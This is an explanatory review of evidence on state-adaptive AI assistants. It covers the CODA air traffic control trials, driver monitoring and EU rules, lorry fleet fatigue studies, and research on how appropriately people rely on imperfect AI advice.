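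The sensors were lighter than most laboratory equipment. CODA's *Description of the final validation platform* (2025) specifies a headset with eight moistened electrodes, five over the front of the head and three further back, and a second device for pulse and skin conductance. The team planned to calibrate both to each controller using recordings from the previous November. The software would then rate workload, stress and mental fatigue as low, medium or high once a minute, and vigilance as low or high.

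According to Bonelli, EEG assessed all four states reliably in real time. Forecasts of workload and fatigue matched expectations reasonably well, but those of stress and vigilance were less accurate and tended to stay the same. The forecasting model had shown the same weakness in its first test with three controllers. A forecast that hardly changes can still be right much of the time if the controller's state is usually stable, but it can't predict the changes that the assistant needs to anticipate.

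Bonelli's presentation reports these outcomes, without figures or statistical tests:

| Outcome | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Teaming overall | Generally positive effect |
| Vigilance and situation awareness | Improved |
| Stress and fatigue | Reduced |
| Mental workload | No significant change |
| Responsibilities, tasks and new procedures | Relatively clear |
| CODA's way of allocating flights | Logical and efficient |
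| Interface | Relatively supportive, with room for improvement |
| Safety | Maintained in normal conditions, with fewer conflicts in peak traffic |
| Operational efficiency | Slightly improved |
| Cost efficiency | No measurable improvement |
| Traffic handled by the sector | No measurable effect |

The reduction in conflicts looks like the most important result for safety, but it may have come from adding a second controller. The CODA project did not build the AI that would handle the delegated flights, and the team planned for a controller at another console to play that part. If they kept to the plan, two trained people shared the traffic at its peaks and should have missed fewer conflicts than one would. A real AI might do as well, or it might make mistakes that a controller would not.

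Having a person play the AI is a sensible way to test the division of work before anyone builds the system. It can show whether controllers understand and accept the proposals, but not that the sector would be safer with software as the second controller.

The result for traffic handled is easier to explain, because scripted patterns fix in advance how many aircraft arrive and leave little room for a sector to handle more. Bonelli expects that CODA will probably allow higher capacity, but the simulation did not measure this.

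CODA's *Exploratory Research Plan* (2024) includes both reference scenarios and scenarios with the assistant. Comparing them would measure the total effect of delegating flights, but not how much the headset contributed.

### Whether workload fell

A July 2025 post on CODA's website says that the project's validation activities showed "improvements in workload, stress, and fatigue". Bonelli agrees about stress and fatigue but reports no significant change in workload.

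The post summarises the project's final research report, D6.3, which covers all three exercises, while Bonelli's results come from the March simulation alone. This difference does not explain the disagreement, because the other two exercises were poorly suited to showing a reduction in workload. One was a workshop about the concept. The other, in November 2024, recorded controllers at work so that the team could calibrate its forecasts. CODA's *Validation Exercise 2* (2025) describes the sensors, questionnaires and simulated traffic used in that exercise, but no assistant that took over any of the work.

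Perhaps workload fell slightly in March, but not by a statistically significant amount, and whoever wrote the post counted this as an improvement. The post may also reflect what workshop participants expected. Neither the post nor Bonelli's account includes numbers that would settle the question. Bonelli's account deserves more weight because it concerns one identified test and gives reasons for the result: controllers were still learning to use the system, and they had to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing.

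The effort of learning should shrink with practice, so a longer trial might show a benefit that a single week did not, but the work of monitoring will remain. Delegation saves controllers little work if they keep checking every flight they have delegated. If they stop, their workload will fall, but they will be less ready to take a flight back when something goes wrong.

### What four participants can prove

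Suppose that workload had fallen for all four controllers. A sign test asks how surprising that would be if CODA made no difference. Each controller's rating would then be as likely to rise as to fall, leaving ties aside, and the chance that all four would fall is

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 0.0625

A two-sided test also counts the equally extreme case in which all four ratings rise, so p = 0.125. That is above the usual limit of 0.05, even though all four ratings moved in the same direction. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 with five people and 0.031 with six, so a trial needs at least six people to produce a significant result by this test.

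A t-test can do better because it uses the size of each change as well as its direction. But with only four changes, p will be low only if they are similar. If workload fell by 2, 6, 12 and 20 points, p would be about 0.08 despite the large average drop of 10 points. If it fell by 8, 9, 11 and 12 points, the average would be the same but p would be below 0.01.

Counting runs instead of people would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If each of the four controllers worked through all three traffic patterns and workload fell every time, a sign test on the twelve results would give p = 0.0005. But a controller who liked the system might well give it good ratings all three times, and those ratings would be little evidence of how a fifth controller would respond.

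Small samples make it just as hard to show that an assistant has no effect. Suppose CODA reduced workload by half a standard deviation, which is Johnson's average for adaptive automation. If each controller worked both with and without CODA, and the changes varied between people about as much as the ratings themselves, researchers would need about 34 controllers for an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. With four, they would usually miss it. A finding of "no significant change" is therefore compatible with either a useful reduction in workload or an increase.

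The trial also measured many outcomes, which makes a false positive more likely. Ten independent tests at the 0.05 level would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, even if CODA had no effect. The improvements in vigilance, stress and fatigue could be real, but without figures for each controller nobody can tell how consistent they were.

The simulation is still useful, because four controllers are enough to show whether people understand an interface, and one controller's confusion can reveal a fault worth fixing. CODA was at an early stage of development, and Bonelli presents some of its results as evidence that a simple version is feasible. The trial is much stronger evidence of feasibility than of any estimate of the benefit.

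### The Human-Machine Performance Envelope

CODA's team also wanted a single measure of how well a controller and an AI work together. Their Human-Machine Performance Envelope combines three kinds of evidence. Physiological signals indicate the controller's mental state, questionnaires cover topics such as trust, acceptance and situation awareness, and system logs record what happened to the traffic, including safety and the number of instructions.

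Bonelli reports that the envelope was a strong indicator of collaboration between controller and AI. He suggests that a future assistant could use the envelope in real time to adjust its level of help to each controller's limits instead of using fixed thresholds. That would fit the evidence that people differ widely in their physiological signals and in how much traffic they find hard to handle.

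To show that the envelope indicates good collaboration, researchers need to compare it with a separate judgement of collaboration. For example, experienced controllers could watch recordings and rate how well the person and the AI coordinated, without seeing the envelope's score. Ratings from the participants themselves would be a weaker test because their questionnaires are already part of the score. A controller who enjoyed using the system would tend to raise both the score and the rating.

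Any single score can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a score adds up three ratings out of ten, for mental state, questionnaires and traffic. A team rated 7 on all three would score 21, but so would a team rated 9, 9 and 3, in which the controller is relaxed and content while aircraft come too close together. Requiring a minimum for safety, regardless of the other ratings, would prevent this.

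The envelope score measures how well people work with a system. This is useful to know whatever the system is called, but it does not establish whether CODA is a teammate. A controller using a well-designed radar display might also be calm, satisfied and safe, and so score well on all three kinds of evidence, even though the display has no role of its own and does not adjust to the controller.

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope via PID-LASSO* (February 2026) tests a related idea with more people. It concerns the individual operator's performance envelope, the range of conditions in which performance stays acceptable. The concept dates from 1985 and allows one factor to compensate for another. For example, a controller under high workload may still do well if he is alert and not too stressed.

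Twenty professional controllers took part, and the researchers analysed data from 17. Each controller handled dense traffic for 24 minutes. For the first eight minutes they had extra tools, including one that adjusted aircraft speeds to resolve conflicts. They then worked for eight minutes with ordinary equipment. In the last eight minutes the tools came back but malfunctioned, so the software might mark a conflict as being dealt with but do nothing about it.

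The researchers used EEG to estimate workload, attention, vigilance, stress and effort every second, then modelled how each factor influenced the others. The resulting envelope score correlated strongly with performance. The factors were more closely connected when controllers performed best than when they performed worst.

The performance index measured something narrower than traffic safety. It combined an expert's rating of each phase, the controller's own rating once a minute, and the time the controller took to give that rating. A quick answer may show that a controller has attention to spare, but a busy controller is right to deal with the aircraft before answering.

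Some of the connections between factors may come from how the researchers calculated the measures. They measured effort by theta activity at the front of the head, and workload by the same theta activity divided by alpha activity further back, so a rise in frontal theta raises both measures. Artefacts also affected about 20% of the recording on average, and the researchers replaced those stretches with synthetic values.

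The tools turned on, turned off and malfunctioned at the same times for every controller, regardless of the controller's state. The experiment therefore tested only a way of measuring that state, and an assistant that used the measurement to time its help would need a separate trial.

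## Results from driver monitoring on the road

Cameras already watch the drivers of many cars and lorries, so researchers can study driver monitoring over millions of kilometres of normal work. No comparable data exist for CODA or the cockpit prototypes. Most driver monitoring systems are also much simpler than those systems, since they only estimate whether the driver is awake and looking at the road, and warn the driver if not. In the lorry fleets studied, drivers nodded off far less often once the warnings began, but there is little evidence yet about crashes.

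### From closed eyes to a stopped car

A typical system has a small dashboard camera and infrared lights that let it see the driver at night and through most sunglasses. In each frame, software finds the driver's face and estimates how far the eyelids are open, where the eyes are pointing and which way the head is turned. It needs to track the eyes as well as the head because a driver can read a phone in his lap by lowering only his eyes. Engineers call that a "lizard" movement, and turning the whole head an "owl" movement.

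The software then measures how long each behaviour lasts. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), part of a scheme that rates the safety of new cars in Europe, uses these thresholds:

| State | Sign |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | One look away from the road lasting 3 to 4 seconds |
| Short distraction | Repeated glances away that add up to 10 seconds within 30 |
| Microsleep | Eyes closed for 1 to 2 seconds |
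| Sleep | Eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive | Eyes closed for 6 seconds or more, or no look back at the road within 3 seconds of a distraction warning |

Carmakers earn points for how the car then responds. It can show a warning and add a sound or vibration. It can also make its collision and lane-keeping systems more sensitive, so that they activate earlier while the driver is distracted or drowsy. If the driver is unresponsive, an emergency function can slow the car to a stop or a crawl while keeping it in lane and away from the vehicle ahead. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 167 metres in the six seconds it may take to classify a sleeping driver as unresponsive.

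Adjusting the sensitivity of the safety systems is the clearest everyday example of a state-adaptive assistant, because the car changes its own behaviour to suit the driver's condition. This adjustment also tolerates mistakes fairly well, since the car only reacts more quickly for a while if the camera wrongly registers a distraction.

### What EU law requires

EU law has separate rules for drowsiness and distraction. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which has applied since July 2022, covers drowsiness warnings in cars, vans, lorries and buses that can exceed 70 km/h. The vehicle must warn a driver who reaches level 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, a nine-point self-rating on which 8 means "sleepy, some effort to keep awake". It may warn as early as level 7.

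Drowsy drivers make fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and they wander more within the lane, so these systems can detect drowsiness from steering and lane data without a camera.

To get approval, the manufacturer tests the system on at least ten people, who usually rate their own sleepiness about every five minutes. A system can pass with an average sensitivity above 40%, or above 35% on an open road, so a legal system can miss more than half of the drowsy episodes in its test. The Commission justified the low requirement partly by the "relative immaturity" of the technology. The regulation requires designers to minimise errors, but the pass mark includes no limit on false alarms. A system that warned every driver every few minutes would get a perfect score on sensitivity. Drivers can silence the warnings, which return the next time they start the vehicle.

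(The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation based on this one in March 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs.)

The distraction rule requires the car to track the driver's gaze. Under the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), the car must warn a driver who has looked down at areas such as the lap or footwell for 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 km/h or more. The system may use a camera but may not identify the person. Drivers can turn the warnings off until the next start, as they can with drowsiness warnings. All new cars and vans in the EU have needed a distraction warning since 7 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026).

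This rule covers only single long looks, so a driver who reads a phone for three seconds, glances up for one and goes back to reading might never trigger the compulsory warning. Euro NCAP's running total would detect this pattern after about 13 seconds, but carmakers use it to earn points and the law doesn't require it.

### Alarms and phone calls in lorry fleets

The most informative fleet study covers almost 80 million kilometres driven by 342 lorries from one Australian freight company between 2011 and 2015. It separates the effect of an alarm in the cab from the effect of also telling the employer.

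In the first stage, the cameras recorded without giving any feedback. In the second stage, the system sounded an alarm and shook the driver's seat whenever it detected fatigue. In the third, the camera maker's monitoring centre also alerted the company, which could call the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement. Throughout, trained staff checked a three-second video of each detection and counted it only if the driver's eyes had been closed for at least 1.5 seconds.

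| Result | No feedback | Alarm | Alarm and employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue events per 1,000 hours driven | 56 | 18 | 1.3 |
| Trips with at least one event | 3.7% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Chance of an event in the first three hours | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0.3% |

After adjustment for hours driven and differences between lorries, events were 66% less frequent with the alarm and 94% less frequent when the employer was also involved. The 16 lorries present in all three stages showed a similar pattern. A study of 49 lorries in South Africa with the same technology found a 93% reduction when alarms went to both driver and employer.

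Waking drivers up probably explains little of this decline. The alarm sounds only after the system has detected an event, so it can do little to prevent the first event of a trip. Yet the share of trips with any event fell about as steeply as the total number of events, so something must have changed before the drivers' eyes closed. They may have slept more or taken breaks sooner, because they remembered an earlier alarm or didn't want a call from the office. The company may also have improved its rosters. The researchers had no record of what the company did after each report, and they did not know who was driving.

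The study also lacked a comparison group, so any improvement that would have happened anyway was counted as an effect of the cameras. The company already had a strong safety programme and had introduced new information on fatigue around the time of the first stage. The camera maker funded the study, employed one of the researchers and ran the centre that judged the videos. Some sunglasses block the infrared light, so drivers could have worn them to avoid those calls. Even so, a drop from 56 events to about one is too large to dismiss, and the further drop after the employer became involved is the most useful finding for designers of such systems.

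### Drivers who learn the timing

The lorry drivers in the Australian study did all the driving themselves. Partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises, so it needs a way to keep the driver attentive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, worked with MIT on two studies of how drivers respond over several weeks.

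*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 first-time Autopilot users who had a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car inferred attention from force on the steering wheel. If it detected no force, it flashed a blue light and displayed a message. It then added beeps, usually after about 15 seconds. As a last resort, it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

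Over the month, the drivers triggered more reminders but let fewer escalate. Reminders that stopped at the first stage rose from an estimated 262 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 331 in the fourth, while those that went further fell from 4.2 to 1.5. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a reminder ended. Around first-stage reminders, they spent more time looking away from the road and on activities unrelated to driving. They seem to have learned how long they could do other things before the car made a noise.

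Long lapses became rarer, which is probably good for safety, but the study can't show whether drivers were less distracted overall. Mueller and colleagues analysed only the period from ten seconds before each reminder to ten seconds after it, and nobody drove without reminders for comparison. Nine of the 16 lockouts came in the first week and only one in the fourth, so the lockouts may have deterred misuse, but one driver accounted for 12 of them.

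The steering sensor was also a poor measure of attention. In about half of the first-stage cases with usable video, the driver already had a hand on the wheel when the reminder began. Some drivers cleared a reminder with a knee. A camera would avoid these errors, but drivers could also learn the timing of its reminders. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a car might escalate its reminders sooner for a driver who keeps triggering them, and the EU's distraction rule allows warnings to adapt to earlier events.

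In the second study, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), 29 drivers in three groups borrowed Volvos for four weeks. The table shows how much of their time on major roads they spent on activities such as eating, grooming, or handling a phone or the car's controls, when driving manually and when using Volvo's Pilot Assist.

| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
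|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 17% | 6% | 19% |
| B | 13% | 10% | 7% | 25% |
| C | 15% | 19% | 32% | 34% |

The first two groups were initially less distracted with automation than without it, but more distracted later. But these increases are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of only about 36 minutes.

Group C was distracted about a third of the time throughout, even though its cars had newer software with warnings that became more urgent. The group also drove more than the others, and its training had emphasised the benefits of automation, so the result doesn't show that the new warnings backfired.

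Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when using partial automation than when driving manually, but their mental workload did not differ significantly. An assistant that monitored only workload could easily have missed this change in behavior.

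### Fatigue events and crashes

A drop in fatigue events doesn't necessarily mean an equal drop in crashes. A tired driver may react slowly well before his eyes close for a second and a half. If an alarm keeps him just alert enough to avoid closing them, events could fall by 90% and the risk of a crash by much less. If the company takes him off the road, both should fall. The Australian study included no data on crashes, near misses or lorries drifting out of lane.

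The number of events also depends on where designers set the threshold. In Australia, the National Transport Commission's *Heavy Vehicle Driver Fatigue Project* used a threshold for eye measurements that kept false alarms low but missed some drowsiness.

The available crash figures are hard to interpret. Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* reports figures from Samsara, a company that sells cameras to fleets. Crash rates fell by 73% over 30 months in large fleets that used its full set of AI safety products, compared with 37% in its large fleets overall. But the full set includes coaching and cameras that face the road, so the figures don't isolate the effect of driver monitoring. The fleets that chose to buy the full set were probably also working harder on safety in other ways.

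*AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (2025) tested how well three commercial systems, one of them Samsara's, detected unsafe behaviour, and collected lorry drivers' opinions. Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of cars with driver-facing cameras. Although owners thought some alerts were false, 87% said they kept the system on for most or all of their drives. This is encouraging, because a warning can't help drivers who have switched it off, but neither study measured how many crashes the warnings prevent.

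Researchers can estimate the potential benefit from the causes of past crashes. According to Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries*, distraction and drowsiness contributed to around 40% of the crashes in an Australian study of people who needed hospital treatment. This is an upper limit on what warnings about those two causes could prevent in such crashes. If, say, a system gave a timely warning in half of those cases, and half of the warnings prevented the crash, it would prevent 10% of all the crashes studied:

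0.40 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.10

Nobody has measured the last two numbers well in ordinary traffic. The EU's new rule should eventually provide data, but comparing cars from before and after July 2026 won't isolate the effect of distraction warnings. On the same day, the EU began requiring better forward vision and emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists. A clearer test would compare otherwise identical cars with the warnings on and off.

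### What control rooms can learn

The Australian results suggest that a control room should plan how people will respond to an alarm before it installs the sensors. If the system alerts a supervisor, as CODA's workshop controllers suggested, the supervisor needs to have a relief controller available. Lockridge (2025), in *Driver Monitoring Tech Won't Prevent Crashes Without Fleet Oversight*, describes a fatal crash involving a fatigued Greyhound driver and three parked trucks, and argues that the company had tools that could have revealed the danger but lacked the policy and oversight to act on them.

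Staff also need a reason to cooperate. *Fatigue/Distraction Detection Technology Use in the Australian Road Freight Transport Sector*, a report for Australia's National Heavy Vehicle Regulator, recommends that managers introduce monitoring together with drivers instead of imposing it. This probably matters even more for controllers, whose supervisors may be in the same room.

Trials in control rooms should also last longer. The Tesla drivers' behaviour changed noticeably after the first week, but CODA's final simulation lasted only five days, which is too short to detect similar learning by controllers.

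The technical methods transfer less well to air traffic control. A driver who looks at his lap for four seconds is almost certainly neglecting the road, but a controller who looks away from the radar may be reading flight data or coordinating with a colleague. Long eye closures can reveal that a controller is falling asleep on a quiet night shift, but not that an awake controller is overloaded, and overload is the problem CODA mainly addresses.

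Air traffic control also has no equivalent of the controlled stop. A car can slow to a stop in its lane when the driver stops responding, but the aircraft in a sector have to keep flying, so another controller must be ready to take them over.

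## Whether operators trust and rely on the assistant appropriately

An operator can like an assistant, rate it as trustworthy and still make a mistake by following it. Most trials with pilots and controllers have asked them how much they trusted the assistant. Few have checked what they did when it was wrong, so much of the evidence on that comes from studies of doctors and of volunteers doing laboratory tasks.

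### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is what the person does, such as switching the automation on or following its advice. Trust usually leads to reliance, but an operator may trust an assistant and have no time to use it, or distrust it and still follow its advice because there is no better option.

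Over-reliance means following an assistant when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in after the automated navigation malfunctioned. Under-reliance means rejecting help that would have worked, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's capability. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows changes in capability. A controller has poor resolution if they trust an assistant equally in clear weather, where it is nearly always right, and in thunderstorms, where it often isn't. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions. A controller might trust an assistant to handle transponder codes but not to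 judge fatigue.

Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, which only roughly predicts behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI explained about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with its advice. The pooled gain in trust that Johnson reports for adaptive automation and the trust ratings that Singh and colleagues collected for their learned assistant are therefore weak evidence of better reliance. In the US Army experiment, voluntary handover changed where pilots looked but hardly changed their trust ratings.

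Researchers also know little about how circumstances affect trust, which is a serious gap for assistants that step in when conditions are worst. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) drew on 30 experiments and 16 correlational studies. Trust correlated more strongly with features of the automation (0.41) than with features of the person (0.16), but there were too few studies of environmental factors to calculate an effect.

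### Two measures of reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure reliance by having people decide twice, before and after seeing the advice. They count only cases where the advice contradicts the first decision, because when the two agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

relative AI reliance = wrong decisions corrected after right advice / all wrong decisions that met right advice

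relative self-reliance = right decisions kept after wrong advice / all right decisions that met wrong advice

Suppose a controller and an assistant both judge whether each of 100 pairs of aircraft needs action. The controller is right about 70 pairs and the assistant about 80. They agree on 70 pairs and are both right about 60 of those. Of the other 30 pairs, only the assistant is right about 20 and only the controller is right about 10. The designers then give the assistant a warmer voice and change nothing else.

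| | Plain voice | Warm voice |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, rated 1–7 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Right advice adopted | 14 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Correct final decisions | 82 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

With the warm voice, trust and the use of good advice both go up, but the final decisions are worse. The controller and the assistant together do better than the assistant's own 80 with the plain voice, but worse than it with the warm one. Because trust went up, a trial that used only a questionnaire would have recorded an improvement.

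The two measures have to be read together. Someone who accepts all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and refusing all advice reverses those scores. If a person follows advice at random, their scores add up to about 1, however often they follow it. A total well above 1 suggests that the person can tell good advice from bad.

This check changes the interpretation of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people tried to identify fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. One group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI most. Without highlighting, people followed right advice 30% of the time and wrong advice 28% of the time, so they were mostly ignoring the AI. The researchers instead took the 72% of wrong advice that people rejected as a sign that they could spot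 it.

With highlighting, people accepted correct advice 39% of the time and wrong advice 31% of the time, so they had become slightly better at telling the two apart. Trust ratings were nearly the same with highlighting (4.40) and without it (4.45), so the ratings alone would not have revealed the change.

Neither measure fits an assistant that acts before the operator has seen what it will do. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung et al., 2026) studied this kind of delegation with 23 experienced trivia players, whose teams could either let an AI teammate answer by itself or mute it. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on. But 73% of the muting came after the best moment, by which time the AI might already have lost the team points.

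CODA's strongest mode takes over chores unless the controller objects, so it also requires the controller to delegate. The equivalent measures would be the share of mistaken takeovers that controllers veto and the share of sound ones they allow. Bonelli's account of the CODA simulation includes neither.

### Doctors given imperfect advice

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They first compared its recommendations with the treatment that 6,928 patients had received. Overall, the AI's choices were associated with better outcomes than the doctors'. Doctors would most want help with complex cases, but the AI's advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such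 as patients with abnormal signs in several organ systems.

The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians up to six complex cases each and had a panel of five experts rate every possible treatment.

| What the physician saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal if the physician had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
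| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation did far better than the recommendation alone, but their advantage over unaided physicians was not statistically significant. The experiment is therefore better evidence that physicians resisted bad advice than that the AI helped them.

They withstood poor recommendations partly by adapting them. They tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, with slightly more fluid or a different drug dose, and those choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away. Schemmer and colleagues' measures leave out decisions that match neither the person's first choice nor the advice. They would therefore miss a controller who hears a poor suggested heading and thinks of one better than both the suggestion and their own first choice, so a trial also needs to score the quality of the final decision.

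Physicians also showed signs of over-reliance. Those who saw the AI's recommendation chose that treatment 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who didn't, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. When the AI warned against good treatments, physicians chose them less often.

These physicians read written cases and took a median of 106 seconds on each, whereas an air traffic controller with two aircraft converging may have much less time. The physicians also had not been overloaded before they saw the advice.

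### When a good assistant turns bad

Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, proposes a stress test in which researchers deliberately lower the quality of the AI's advice and measure how much of people's performance remains. Liu tried the idea on data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants.

In one, people chose chess moves with an AI whose suggestions were good 80% of the time for 20 trials and then only 20% of the time. Just before the change, 69.6% of their final moves were good. In the next five trials this fell to 20.8%, about what they would have scored by copying every suggestion, and in the last five it recovered to 32.8%. Liu averages what was left of the original performance:

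(20.8 / 69.6 + 32.8 / 69.6) / 2 = (0.299 + 0.471) / 2 = 0.385

People kept about 39% of their earlier performance. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's advice did not get comparably worse, so the AI caused the drop. People had only ten trials to notice the change, and an air traffic controller might have even fewer chances if an assistant got worse in unusual weather.

The most relevant data for safety-critical work come from 223 participants in a dermatology study, who had an average of 15 years' experience in the field. The AI misled them in five of 24 cases. On those five, they were right 51% of the time before the advice and 44% after it. They gave up a correct judgement about 15% of the time when the AI was wrong, but corrected a mistaken one only 10% of the time when it was right. These experts relied on the AI very little and still didn't rely on it selectively. (The five misleading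 cases may have been unusually deceptive, which would make the comparison look worse.)

Operators need to accept correct advice as well as resist wrong advice. In a similar study of judgements about art, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). A stress test that scored only how well people resist wrong advice would favour assistants that people ignore.

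Liu also reanalysed an experiment in which a tutorial made people better at estimating their own performance on logic problems but did not improve their decisions when the AI misled them. Because the tutorial calibrated people's confidence in themselves rather than in the AI, the result doesn't show that calibrating trust is useless. It shows that a trial should measure people's decisions as well as their self-knowledge.

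### Pilots and controllers

No comparable results seem to exist for current cockpit assistants. The largest recent trial was part of JARVIS, a European project that is developing assistants for pilots, controllers and airports. In autumn 2025, the German Aerospace Center tested the pilots' assistant with 21 commercial pilots, who flew three situations in a simulator, each once with the assistant and once without (DLR, 2025). The assistant, from Collins Aerospace and Boeing, followed radio exchanges with ground control during taxi and take-off, supported decisions in cruise and helped prepare for landing.

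DLR recorded where the pilots looked and which strategic decisions they made, but measured trust from their feedback afterwards. CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots* describes the data as still under evaluation, and no results on trust or reliance appear to have come out since. Neither account mentions giving the pilots deliberately wrong advice. One of DLR's questions was how much pilots need to know about the AI to build "sufficient trust", which assumes that the danger is too little trust.

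The same test is even more important for the JARVIS assistant for air traffic controllers. CODA leaves conflicts to the controller, but JARVIS helps resolve them, so a controller who accepted a wrong suggestion could bring two aircraft too close together. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports a validation session at France's national civil aviation school.

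Flight records are another possible source. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) looks back at how the staff's trust changed during test flights of an aircraft that can fly itself from gate to gate. The safety pilot on board could disengage the autopilot and take the controls. Each takeover is a decision about reliance with real stakes, but researchers would still have to judge whether the pilot was right to step in.

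In 2011, Ewart de Visser and Raja Parasuraman tested imperfect automated help in a simulation of air and ground vehicles, similar to the one Parasuraman and colleagues used in 2009. In the first experiment, a program with low, medium or high reliability identified targets. People and the program did better together than either did alone, which is Schemmer and colleagues' standard for appropriate reliance. The second experiment compared working without the program, with a static version, and with an adaptive version that responded to task load. People reported more trust, more self-confidence and less workload with the adaptive version.

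Those gains in the second experiment are in ratings, so they don't show that adaptive help made people better at catching the program's mistakes. Higher trust in a program that makes mistakes could equally be a problem. The adaptive help was also triggered by the task rather than by the operator's state.

### Risks of help that follows the operator's state

One risk, especially with assistants that step in when the operator is struggling, is that operators come to count on the help. A controller who expects the assistant to take over chores at the first sign of strain might accept more traffic or wait longer to ask a colleague for help. Drivers adapted in a similar way to their cars' attention reminders, and pilots may have relied on the hints from *AdaptiveCoPilot*.

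Nobody seems to have tested this directly with a state-adaptive assistant. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) considers how intelligent assistants might change attitudes to safety, but it relies on the judgement of three experts, and no operators took part. A direct test would let controllers decide how much traffic to accept, and compare those who know help will come automatically with those who must ask for the same tools.

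Another risk is that help arrives when the operator is least able to check it. Suppose an assistant's advice is wrong in 10% of ordinary moments and 30% of hard ones. A controller accepts wrong advice 20% of the time when calm and 60% of the time when overloaded. Mistakes then get through in

0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of ordinary moments

0.30 × 0.60 = 18% of hard moments

The figures are invented, but they show why a reliance test in a quiet sector could be badly misleading. Better sensing makes this worse, because an assistant that detects overload accurately gives more of its advice when the work is hard.

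Researchers have only partly tested whether workload affects how often operators reject an assistant's wrong advice. Sivaraman and colleagues found that their AI's advantage shrank in complex cases, but they did not vary the physicians' workload. A full test would give the same operators the same wrong advice at low and high workload and measure how often they rejected it. Accepting wrong advice matters less for chores such as transponder codes, where a mistake is usually easy to reverse, than for conflicts or diversions.

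An assistant can also misread the operator. A controller who feels alert but sees a "FATIGUE" warning may conclude that the whole system is unreliable and ignore its next correct traffic advice. In Lee and See's terms, the controller's trust would lack specificity. FOCUS sometimes misread where pilots were looking, but its trial did not measure whether they then discounted correct prompts. This risk seems to be untested as well. A simple experiment could give half the participants false readings of their own state, keep the advice equally accurate for everyone, and compare the two groups' relative AI reliance.

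The trivia tournament suggests a way to limit the damage. One AI teammate interrupted a question early to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team immediately asked to mute it. A muted AI could no longer interrupt, but it still offered suggestions in the rounds where humans made the final decision. An air traffic assistant could likewise let a controller switch off help triggered by fatigue or stress and keep the traffic advice.

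### Sensing trust itself

An assistant might estimate how much its operator trusts it and adjust when that trust is too high or too low. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for emergency teams that would infer trust from brain activity, heart signals and eye movements, and adjust its explanations to match. An overloaded person would get a short summary, and a stressed person would get an early, calming explanation. The proposal is conceptual and reports no experiment.

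It is doubtful that the system could estimate trust from workload, stress and emotion, because a pilot whose aircraft has just been struck by lightning is stressed whether or not he trusts the assistant. Classifiers are already poor at recognising workload in people they were not trained on. Trust is less directly related to the signals than workload is, and the only labels for training a classifier would be questionnaires or behaviour.

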